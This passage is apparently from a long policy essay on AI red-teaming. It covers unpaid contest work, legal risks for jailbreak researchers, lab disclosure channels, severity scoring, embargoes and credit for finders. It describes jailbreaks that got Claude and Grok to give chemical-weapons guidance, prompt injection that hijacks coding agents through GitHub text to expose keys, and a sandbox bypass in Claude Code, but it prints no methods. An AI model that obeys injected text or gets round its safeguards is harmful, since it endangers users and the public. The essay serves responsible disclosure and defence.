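Labs with revenues in the billions get a great deal of cheap or free work from contestants and volunteers. Some of those people object, like the artists who protested about testing OpenAI's video generator Sora without pay. But many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed would have done the work anyway, and it would be odd to call someone exploited for spending an afternoon on a puzzle they enjoyed.

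The objection is stronger when a company organises the work and profits from it. A game-like design helps newcomers learn, but it also leads people to work more hours for the same prize money. Gray Swan's weekly Proving Ground challenges, which began in June 2025, offer practice, a public profile and a better chance in later prize contests. The company adds to its collection of attacks even if a person who spends months on the challenges wins nothing.

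Gray Swan answers that the practice leads to jobs. It promised the ten best contestants of 2025 fast-tracked interviews with the company or the UK institute, and says it has connected "dozens of participants to contracts and jobs". For those people, the unpaid hours may have been well worth it. But the Arena's community has about 15,000 members, so even 100 jobs would be enough for fewer than 1% of them. An organiser that advertises careers should publish how many members it has and how many have found work through it.

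Unpaid work also limits who can take part. A parent with two jobs or a student who needs to earn the rent can't spend 15 hours on a contest that will probably pay nothing. Participants are therefore more likely to have good salaries and free evenings, as Bettridge did. This weakens the main argument for crowds, because the poorest users of a product, who may rely on its advice the most, are the least likely to test it.

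Legal limits also exclude some people. The Arena's 2025 terms barred people in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba, and left winners elsewhere to check whether they could legally accept the money. The ban on people in Iran excludes many native Farsi speakers, who could test models as Roya Pakzad did. The NIST exercise was open only to American residents.

An organiser with a fixed budget could copy the two stages of the NIST exercise and pay everyone who takes part in the second. With $300,000, it could offer $100,000 in prizes for an open first round, then hire the 50 most promising contestants for 40 hours each at $100 an hour, choosing some for their languages or professions as well as their scores. Entrants to the open round would still risk earning nothing, but that round could be short, with the long hours left for the paid round.

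## Reporting a flaw and making it public

People who enter a contest or join a bounty have permission to attack the model, but someone who finds a jailbreak independently usually doesn't and may have no obvious place to report it.

Imagine a doctoral student with ordinary paid accounts who finds a method that gets Anthropic's Claude to answer most questions about making chemical weapons. The method also works on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The student has no contract with either company, wants both companies to fix the flaw, and hopes to publish a paper about it.

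### Breaking the terms of use

The student has almost certainly broken both companies' rules already. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of service for popular AI systems prohibited jailbreaks and made no clear exception for research. The companies wrote these terms to deter criminals, but a student who sends the same prompts also breaks them.

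The most likely penalty for a researcher is losing their account. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't tell how common this was. In the case they describe, Midjourney gave no warning or reason when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and a ban on their credit card and email address makes it hard to open a new account.

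A suspension can also stop unrelated projects that need the same account. Some researchers therefore pick milder problems, or test downloadable models, which they can't be locked out of. Longpre and colleagues heard about these effects only from people who did safety research anyway, so their evidence leaves out anyone who gave up the idea.

A company could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits against people who use a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite involve ordinary security research. Their AI example comes from the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.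 The newspaper was suing for copyright infringement, which put it in a very different position from a student reporting a bug, but the case shows that a lab is willing to make this argument.

The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bounty company HackerOne, says the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, for instance, isn't looking for a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

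### The request for a copyright exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular activities from section 1201. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, asked that it also cover other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research, while trade groups called the proposal too broad.

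The Register of Copyrights recommended refusing the request in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The Register accepted that the research was important and probably didn't infringe copyright, but concluded that the obstacle was the companies' terms of service and their control over accounts, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change. The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act. The Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in full, according to the Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

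The refusal still helped researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy concludes from it that three common techniques don't by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban and getting around rate limits. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the analysis, had argued for the exemption on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council, but the reading fits the Register's finding that the conduct "does not appear to implicate section 1201".

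The student is therefore fairly safe from a section 1201 claim over the jailbreak itself, but could still face one for breaking encryption. The risks under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the terms of service haven't changed. Another round of exemption requests is under way, and the first comments are due on December 7, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Even if a request succeeded, a lab could still close the student's account.

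### A legal and a technical safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues propose that labs make two voluntary promises to researchers who test in good faith and follow set rules. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a lab would agree not to sue. The lab would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, waive any terms of use that forbid it, and publicly confirm the researcher's good faith if somebody else sued.

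The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. The lab would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, offer an open appeals process and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It would also run an access programme with independent reviewers, who could not reject a project because the results might embarrass the lab.

Researchers need a lab to promise both not to sue them and not to close their accounts. Closing an account can end a project even without a lawsuit, and a lab that leaves the account open can still sue later. In return, researchers would test only the systems the lab lists, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

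The technical half is harder to provide because a lab's monitoring software can't easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits vet researchers in advance. Each institution would get its own API keys and be responsible for their misuse. Meta already shares social media data with researchers through the University of Michigan in a similar way. Vetting by institutions would suit the doctoral student, but not an unaffiliated volunteer. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a lab could also choose only friendly institutions.

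Anyone can appeal, but an appeal helps only after the lab has suspended the account. A researcher might lose weeks of work waiting for a decision.

Neither promise would protect the student from prosecution. In some places, asking a model for some kinds of content, especially certain images, is a crime whatever the purpose, and a company can't waive criminal law. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to separately protect this kind of testing.

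### Which labs offer protection

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, summarised the 2024 findings as showing that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI saw an early draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this covered.

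Anthropic promises in its public bounty rules of May 2026 not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. But it decides who has done so in its "sole determination", a kind of discretion Longpre and colleagues had objected to two years earlier. The rules also exclude jailbreaks from the programme, so the student can't be sure the promise applies. They contain no promise to keep a tester's account open.

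In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that does so promises to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service and support the researcher if a third party sues. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so the student would need one from Anthropic and another from SpaceXAI.

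OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond when CyberScoop asked for comment on the framework. Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, but four months later the bounty's rules still contained Anthropic's own clause, which was narrower than the framework.

### Whom to tell

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) is the most detailed survey of reporting channels. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks, so they write partly as dissatisfied users of these channels.

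They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading labs with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. The table lists their findings and further routes from Anthropic's own pages.

| Route | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Paid, with an NDA |
| Anthropic's biology form (January 2026) | Anyone with a universal jailbreak | Unpaid |
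| Anthropic's cyber channel for Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | Unpaid, no NDA, publication after agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic's email addresses for jailbreaks | Anyone | No reward offered |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Paid, with an NDA |
| Google's feedback button and legal complaint form | Any user | No way to track a report or describe the method |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | No reply beyond an automated one in the case they describe |
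| Meta's vulnerability programme | Nobody with a jailbreak | Excludes jailbreaks |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are too harsh on Anthropic when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons directly to developers. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered anyone a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic excludes red-teaming from the flaws covered but still welcomes emails about jailbreaks.

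These routes still don't fit the student's case well. The form is for biology, but the jailbreak produces chemical weapons advice. A universal jailbreak might well work for biology too, but the student would have to ask more forbidden questions to find out. Anthropic's disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, gives a different email address from the bounty rules of May 2026. The company promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but that may not apply to jailbreaks, which both documents put out of scope. The student would do best to write to both addresses.

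In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address a universal jailbreak for Grok, with screenshots of the results, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. A report this serious deserved an answer, though one case doesn't show how the company treats every report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore emailed reports of flaws because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but ignoring the email offers little protection. The sender still has a copy, and a company that received a warning and did nothing may look worse in court than one that tried to fix the problem. An overworked safety team would explain the silence just as well.

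Barton-Cooper and Gleave often had to contact acquaintances on the right teams at a lab to get attention for a finding. Even then, labs disputed how serious the finding was, set their own timetable for a fix and didn't guarantee that they would act.

### Why Anthropic's cyber channel is more open

Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks is far less restrictive than its biology bounty, which is private and requires an NDA. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 without signing an NDA, can tell other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

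Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreigners from using it, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past some of its cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut the model down for everyone. The timing supports their explanation, since Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted on June 30, announced both the new channel and the end of the restrictions.

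Treating the two subjects differently also makes sense for safety, because developers can patch a software vulnerability that a jailbroken model finds, but nobody can patch a dangerous fact about a virus. This justifies keeping the model's answers secret, but not forbidding a researcher to mention that a jailbreak existed.

The cyber channel's main weakness is that it doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a dishonest finder may sell it on the black market. Researchers who need the income may also prefer to look for flaws that qualify for a bounty.

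### What to send

Anthropic asks for a description of the flaw, its severity, its possible effects and the steps needed to reproduce it, with screenshots or other proof. It also asks that each report cover only one flaw and mention any plans to publish. A student reporting a flaw should also record the exact model, date and settings, since the lab may change the model before anyone reads the report.

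Anthropic tells security researchers not to exploit a flaw further than they need to prove that it exists. One bad answer proves that a jailbreak works, but the student can show that it is universal only by trying it on many dangerous questions. Each attempt breaks the terms again and makes a suspension more likely. A sensible compromise is to test a small, varied set of questions, then stop and let the lab's staff do the rest of the testing.

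Anthropic's safe harbour doesn't cover reports that involve threats, demand payment or set conditions. A student who writes "fix this in 90 days or I publish" might therefore lose protection. The student could instead write "I plan to present this work in March", which gives Anthropic the information it asked for.

A standard format for reporting AI flaws would save researchers from guessing what each lab wants. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, recommends one. It also recommends that developers accept reports of a wide range of flaws under a safe harbour, and calls for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected.

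### Deciding how serious a jailbreak is

A lab has to decide how quickly to act on a report, and outsiders may disagree with its decision. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how the Fable 5 dispute escalated. Anthropic called the flaw narrow, and the administration stressed that a credible partner had reported it. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same software vulnerabilities and all could produce the one attack demonstration that Amazon had obtained. By then, users had gone almost three weeks without Fable 5.

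In response, Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the draft that Anthropic published, a jailbreak gets a score on each of four measures:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
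- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets CJS-0, whatever its other scores would be.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

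The lab can raise the level if the score seems to understate the danger, but it can't lower it. This makes it harder for a company to play down an embarrassing report, though the company's own staff may still set the four scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the lab would publish how often this happened.

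A method that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, while one that is already public gets the maximum score. This correctly measures immediate danger, but a lab that fixed flaws strictly in order of severity would fix a jailbreak that a stranger posted on social media sooner than the same jailbreak reported confidentially by a student. Labs could avoid this by setting a maximum time for fixing confidentially reported flaws too.

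The framework also covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it can't be used to grade the student's chemical weapons report. CNAS suggests a scale that would work for any subject. It would be based on how many requests a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are, how widely the method has spread, and whether it works only for a single message or also for a long task by an agent.

### How long to wait

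Anthropic asks people who find a flaw not to discuss it publicly until it notifies them in writing, and it sets no deadline for doing so. The 90-day deadline usual for ordinary software would let them plan when to publish. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing so that customers aren't harmed.

Anthropic sets firmer dates when it finds flaws in other organisations' software. It aims to publish the details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, or after a patch comes out, unless it has a compelling security reason to do otherwise. Safeguards may well take longer to repair than ordinary software, which would justify a longer period for flaws in Anthropic's own safeguards, but not the lack of any date.

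Google argues that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right way to address them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a lab block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports them. Within three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But Anthropic was under exceptional pressure, and the classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming.

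The case also shows why it's hard to say when a lab has fixed a jailbreak. A software patch can close a hole completely, but even the new classifier occasionally let answers through. Anthropic says those answers weren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If the student has to wait for a perfect fix, the paper may never appear. A lab and a finder could instead agree on a test, such as blocking 99 of 100 attempts, and a date after which the finder may publish a general account even if the lab hasn't passed the test.

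### When one jailbreak affects several labs

The student's method works on both Claude and Grok. Anthropic says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies, and advises them to send each company a separate report. But if Anthropic fixes the flaw in a month and SpaceXAI never replies, publishing the method would still put the public at risk from Grok.

Many businesses build products on a lab's model through its API, and a flaw in the model may affect them all, so more companies may need to know about it than a student who finds it can identify. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a 2024 workshop that it was unclear whom to tell in such cases, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Carlini had once worked as a penetration tester, a job in which rules set out whom to notify and when.

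The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) solves this problem for ordinary software. It has accepted reports since 1988, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. It arranges fixes with all the affected companies, sets an embargo while they work, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. A company can't keep a flaw secret indefinitely, because CERT/CC also has the report.

In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. With it, the student could write one report instead of searching for several email addresses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage and note that it depends on labs choosing to take part. CERT/CC can contact SpaceXAI, but the company may not answer.

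The CERT/CC approach also fits AI flaws imperfectly. CERT/CC usually advises people to install a fixed version, but only the lab can fix a chatbot, and it may have to do so again when someone rewords the attack. A lab also can't recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it, so for those models an embargo may only delay the damage.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose a separate clearing house for AI. It would check submitters' identities, take reports all year and grade them by one published standard, with help from outside specialists. It would notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would pay the finder a bounty funded by the labs and help them publish. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the lab took to fix them.

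Those figures could put more pressure on an unresponsive lab than another private email would. But a clearing house that depends on labs for bounty money would have the same problem as other testers with few clients. It would also hold working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. It could reduce that risk by deleting full prompts once the labs had confirmed their fixes.

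CNAS would give the job to the government instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other companies' models and authorise publication. Labs would find it hard to ignore these agencies after what happened to Fable 5. But the National Security Agency also spies on foreign computer systems, so researchers abroad might hesitate to send it a working cyber jailbreak. A government that authorises publication could also keep an embarrassing flaw quiet. An independent clearing house that must notify the government but doesn't need its permission to publish seems better.

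In the meantime, labs can warn one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to an information-sharing agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for published data on how much the labs use it. They don't name SpaceXAI as a member, so the student can't assume Anthropic will pass on the warning about Grok.

### What to publish

Labs have a good case for keeping some details secret. A full prompt lets people with no skill repeat the attack, and a small change to the prompt may get it past the fix. A dangerous answer remains dangerous even if the jailbreak no longer works. The student shouldn't publish the full prompt or any dangerous answer it produced.

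Describing a flaw in general terms is much safer than publishing the full details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that NDAs should protect full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work at a high level once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. They also want exceptions that let researchers warn governments and other affected labs. Many academics already limit the detail they publish. The studies that the Copyright Office reviewed redacted or shortened the models' answers, or gave only a few examples.

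Publishing less detail about a flaw makes the claim harder to check. When the jailbreaker Pliny posted on X that they had got Fable 5 to reveal useful information on sensitive subjects, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. Pliny had published several screenshots, but readers would have needed expert knowledge, and perhaps the full answers, to judge who was right. An independent body could examine the evidence in private and publish a grade.

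If a lab never responds, the student can still publish something useful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave published an account of the xAI report ten months after Barton-Cooper sent it. They named the company, gave the month and described the kind of harm, but left out the method. Publishing the same kinds of details about Grok would warn the public without giving attackers the jailbreak. For Claude, the student should first ask Anthropic for written permission, because publishing without it would break the conditions of the company's safe harbour.

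## Giving credit for a finding

If a student waits for Anthropic's permission to publish a jailbreak, someone else may publish it first. The student would then want proof of having found it, because credit for a discovery can lead to a job or a grant. That proof depends mostly on the lab, since hardly anyone else saw the student's report.

### Forms of credit

| Form | What it shows | Who gains most |
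|---|---|---|
| Name in a system card | The lab let the tester examine the model | Firms and nonprofits that want more assessments |
| Separate report | What the tester did and concluded, in the tester's own words | Grant-funded groups |
| Co-authorship of a paper | A share in the research | Academics |
| CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws | A particular flaw was real | Security researchers |
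| Hall of fame, a company's public list of people who reported flaws | The company accepted at least one report | Newcomers looking for work |
| Leaderboard place | How the tester did against others at the same task | Contestants and volunteers |

The lab writes the system card, so testers have little control over how it describes their work. Apollo Research benefits more from these descriptions by keeping its own list of them. The list covers 16 system cards from August 2024 to July 2026, 12 of them OpenAI's, and gives what Apollo tested and its main finding for each. Donors can see from it that Apollo has tested for scheming for two years and has reported bad results as well as good ones.

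A single flaw needs only a short credit, with the finder's name, the date and the model. A method needs a citation whenever somebody uses it, because one method can produce many jailbreaks on models that its inventor never tested. People who carry out a full assessment deserve credit even if they find no serious problem, because otherwise testers would need an alarming result to get noticed. Credit also makes them answerable for mistakes. SecureBio publishes corrections to its reports when it finds an error or changes its mind.

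### How computer security credits finders

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) describes the traditional bargain, in which the finder keeps a software flaw secret while the maintainers fix it, and the maintainers in return reply promptly and credit the finder. Valsorda used to teach this to new members of the Go programming language's security team.

The maintainers usually credit the finder in an advisory, a public notice that describes a flaw and tells users what to do about it. They can also give credit in a CVE record. The CVE Program lets many software companies number the flaws in their own products. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) forbid credits in the description of a flaw but allow them in a separate, optional field.

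The credit field in the CVE Program's record format has nine possible roles, including the finder, the reporter who notified the company, the analyst who confirmed the flaw, and the people who wrote and checked the fix. Several people can share the credit, but a company can leave the field empty. OpenAI (2025) promises to credit reporters by name, alias or affiliation, but only if they ask.

### Why most jailbreaks get no CVE

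The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that attackers can exploit to harm "confidentiality, integrity, or availability", or as conditions that let someone violate a security policy. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison reveals no private data and shuts nothing down, so it doesn't fit the first part well. It might fit the second if a ban on dangerous answers counts as a security policy.

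Another rule counts more clearly against jailbreaks. Getting past an inherently imperfect defence generally isn't a vulnerability, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation fault. Anthropic admits its classifiers are imperfect, so an ordinary jailbreak probably wouldn't qualify. The programming error that testers exposed in Anthropic's first bounty might have qualified, but the public had never used that system, and the rules advise against CVEs for such products.

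OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks of its models, and the company generally doesn't assign CVEs to flaws on its own servers. That is OpenAI's choice, since the CVE Program has a tag for flaws in online services and doesn't let companies refuse a CVE solely because a product uses AI.

The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that CVEs usually belong to the frameworks and applications that load a model, not to the model itself. This makes sense when changing the application would protect users, but it leaves someone who finds a pure jailbreak without a public record of the finding.

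Even under a broader definition, a jailbreak covered by a permanent NDA couldn't get a CVE, because the CVE Program doesn't allow CVEs for flaws that nobody expects to disclose. A lab could still publish its own numbered list of jailbreaks, giving each one's date, model, severity and finder but not the method. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would also credit finders.

### Coding agents and missing CVEs

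Coding agents are AI models that write, review and run software. The case for assigning CVEs to flaws in these agents is much stronger than it is for most jailbreaks, because the flaws can expose users' passwords and secret keys.

Security researcher Aonan Guan showed that strangers could hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub through text the agents read on GitHub. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025, rated the flaw critical (9.4 out of 10) and paid $100. GitHub first dismissed its flaw as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March. Google paid $1,337, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

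None of the three companies issued a CVE or a public advisory, though Anthropic added to the security advice in its documentation. Guan complained that people using older versions might never learn they were at risk. Many security teams rely on scanners that look for CVEs, which would not have flagged the problem.

All three companies confirmed the findings. GitHub told the researchers that their work had "sparked some great internal discussions" but classed the problem as a known architectural limitation. Google added protective instructions to its agent, and Anthropic removed a tool from its agent. Guan told SecurityWeek that neither change fixed the underlying problem, which is that the agents read text from strangers while having access to powerful tools and secret keys.

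GitHub's answer may explain why it had no patch to announce. But users need to be warned about a lasting limitation at least as much as about a bug, because updating the software won't protect them from the limitation. The CVE Program recommends disclosing any flaw that could cause significant harm or that other people need to act on.

The three bounties add up to $1,937, which would have bought less than 20 hours of work from OpenAI's GPT-4 testers. When a bounty pays this little, public credit may be worth more to the finder than the money.

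In April 2026 Guan reported another flaw, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's main coding agent. It could have let an attacker bypass a user's limits on which internet addresses the agent could contact. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate, assigned no CVE and didn't mention the flaw in its release notes, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*.

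Anthropic replied that its own team had found the flaw first. It pointed to a public code change on March 27 and a release on March 31, three days before Guan's report. The OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-written summary, nevertheless credits Guan with the discovery.

Anthropic's dates are a good reason not to pay Guan as the first finder, but they don't justify leaving users uninformed. The flaw had existed for more than five months, and a team whose passwords might have leaked needed to know about it, whoever found it. OpenAI's CVE policy has a similar gap, because it covers only flaws found outside the company's standard internal security processes.

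Even when a flaw gets a CVE, the people who need to know about it may not see it. An earlier flaw in the same part of Claude Code got one, but the record named a software library instead of Claude Code. Guan pointed out that most Claude Code users don't know the library exists.

The companies do issue CVEs for some flaws in coding agents. OSV's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* records one, and Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists another from 2025 for GitHub Copilot. In August 2026 the security company Novee presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that Anthropic released several patches and eventually assigned a CVE. It is hard to see why the flaw that Anthropic had rated 9.4 didn't deserve one too.

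If a flaw is public and the company refuses to assign it a CVE or doesn't reply within 72 hours, the finder can appeal to a supervising organisation in the CVE Program, which must decide whether the flaw qualifies. Since August 25, 2026, companies that assign CVEs have also had to accept requests without terms that would prevent publication, or lose their right to decide first. This should help independent researchers like Guan, but a tester who has already signed an NDA may not be free to make the flaw public.

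### How funding changes the need for credit

Academics need publications when they apply for jobs, and a credit in a system card won't replace one. A doctoral student who spends a year on findings under a permanent NDA may have nothing to put in a thesis. The student could still publish a method developed on downloadable models, if the NDA doesn't cover that work.

Groups funded by grants have to show donors what the last grant achieved. Under an NDA, they may be able to offer only a list of meetings and an assurance that the work was important. A lab could send the donor a confidential letter about the results, but a foundation that wants the public to benefit may reasonably ask for more.

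Firms can accept secrecy more easily because they get paid whether or not their findings are published. They mainly need permission to name the client and describe the kind of work, so that other labs will hire them. Some may even prefer to keep their methods from competitors.

A permanent NDA hurts volunteers the most, because reputation is often their only reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers publish on X instead of signing one. They quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

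Anthropic's NDA lets testers say they took part in the bounty, but this doesn't distinguish the winner from someone who gave up after an hour. Anthropic could give each tester a certificate showing the number of accepted reports and their severity. The certificate would reveal nothing about the method and cost almost nothing to produce. It would also be a public admission that somebody had beaten the safeguards, which may be why labs don't offer such certificates more readily.

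### Duplicates, borrowed methods and anonymity

If two people report the same jailbreak a week apart without knowing about each other, the lab may pay only the first, but it can name both as independent finders at no extra cost. Naming both also discourages people from sending in a half-finished report just to be first.

The lab first has to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. The CVE Program gives two flaws separate numbers if a company can fix each without fixing the other, and recommends a single number when it's unclear. This test works less well for jailbreaks, because one retrained classifier may block two unrelated methods. The lab should therefore compare the methods as well as the fixes.

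A lab may also have found a flaw before an outside tester reports it. At a forum in July, Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom described companies finding a flaw internally and then receiving the same finding from outside months later, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026). If the flaw is still unfixed by then, the outside report is valuable evidence that attackers could find it too, and the tester deserves credit for an independent discovery.

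Anthropic could support its claim about Claude Code with a public code change, but it would have no such proof for a jailbreak its staff had found in private. The lab could give a third party a digital fingerprint of each internal finding, a short string of characters computed from the text that reveals nothing about its contents. If a tester later reports the same jailbreak, the lab can show that its own record is older.

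A tester may also win a bounty with a method from somebody else's paper. This is useful because the lab needs to know whether a published method still works, but the inventor deserves a citation. Private bounties make reuse hard to detect, since the inventor never sees the reports. The lab can ask testers to name their sources, and it can cite those sources in anything it publishes.

Some testers want no public credit, perhaps because they broke a lab's terms of use or their employer disapproves of the work. An alias is often enough, and Pliny has become well known under one. The lab may still need a legal name to pay the reward, but it can keep that name confidential and let the tester claim the finding publicly later. Anonymity is less suitable for a full assessment, because readers can't check an unknown assessor for conflicts of interest.

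### Findings made with AI

Otto (2026), in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 websites used the plugin, and the flaw received a CVE.

The person who directs the model and reports the result should get the credit, because employers and donors can act on credit only when it goes to a person or an organisation. The CVE format already has a "tool" role that a company can use to name the AI. Naming the AI also shows readers how much skill the discovery took, if the finder is honest about how it was used.

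A lab whose own agents find flaws in other companies' software may want credit for them. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for labs that want to assign CVEs to such flaws. People must validate the findings, the lab must check for duplicates, and suppliers that already assign CVEs keep control over their own products. The duplicate check matters to human researchers, who could otherwise lose credit to a lab that searches much faster.

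Valsorda thinks AI has largely ended the old bargain. If anyone can run a model that finds flaws about as well as almost any security researcher, a report no longer gives maintainers rare knowledge, and keeping a flaw secret protects them less. The scarce work now is deciding which reports are real and fixing the flaws.

This argument is strong for public software, because anyone can give the code to a model. It is weaker for AI safeguards, because outsiders usually can't inspect them and human testers still found attacks that Anthropic's Anvil had missed.

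Credit for finding a flaw may become less valuable as more people can do it. Microsoft paid bounties to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from 344 a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*. The average payment fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. Several speakers at the CVE forum wanted more help with fixing flaws, and one called for stronger incentives for that work. Labs could give separate credit to testers who confirm someone else's jailbreak report or suggest a fix that works.

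### A credit clause

Testers can ask for terms like these before they sign a contract or an NDA.

> The Lab will credit the Tester in every public account of the finding, under a name the Tester chooses, or keep the Tester anonymous on request.

"Every public account" includes system cards, papers and advisories. Credit is the default, so testers who don't know to ask for it won't lose it.

> Despite any confidentiality agreement, the Tester may publish the finding's date and severity and the model's name 90 days after reporting a finding that the Lab has accepted. The Lab may extend this period once, by up to 90 days, if the flaw is still open.

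The tester gets something to show an employer or donor, and attackers don't learn the method. The limit on extensions matters because a lab may never fix a jailbreak completely.

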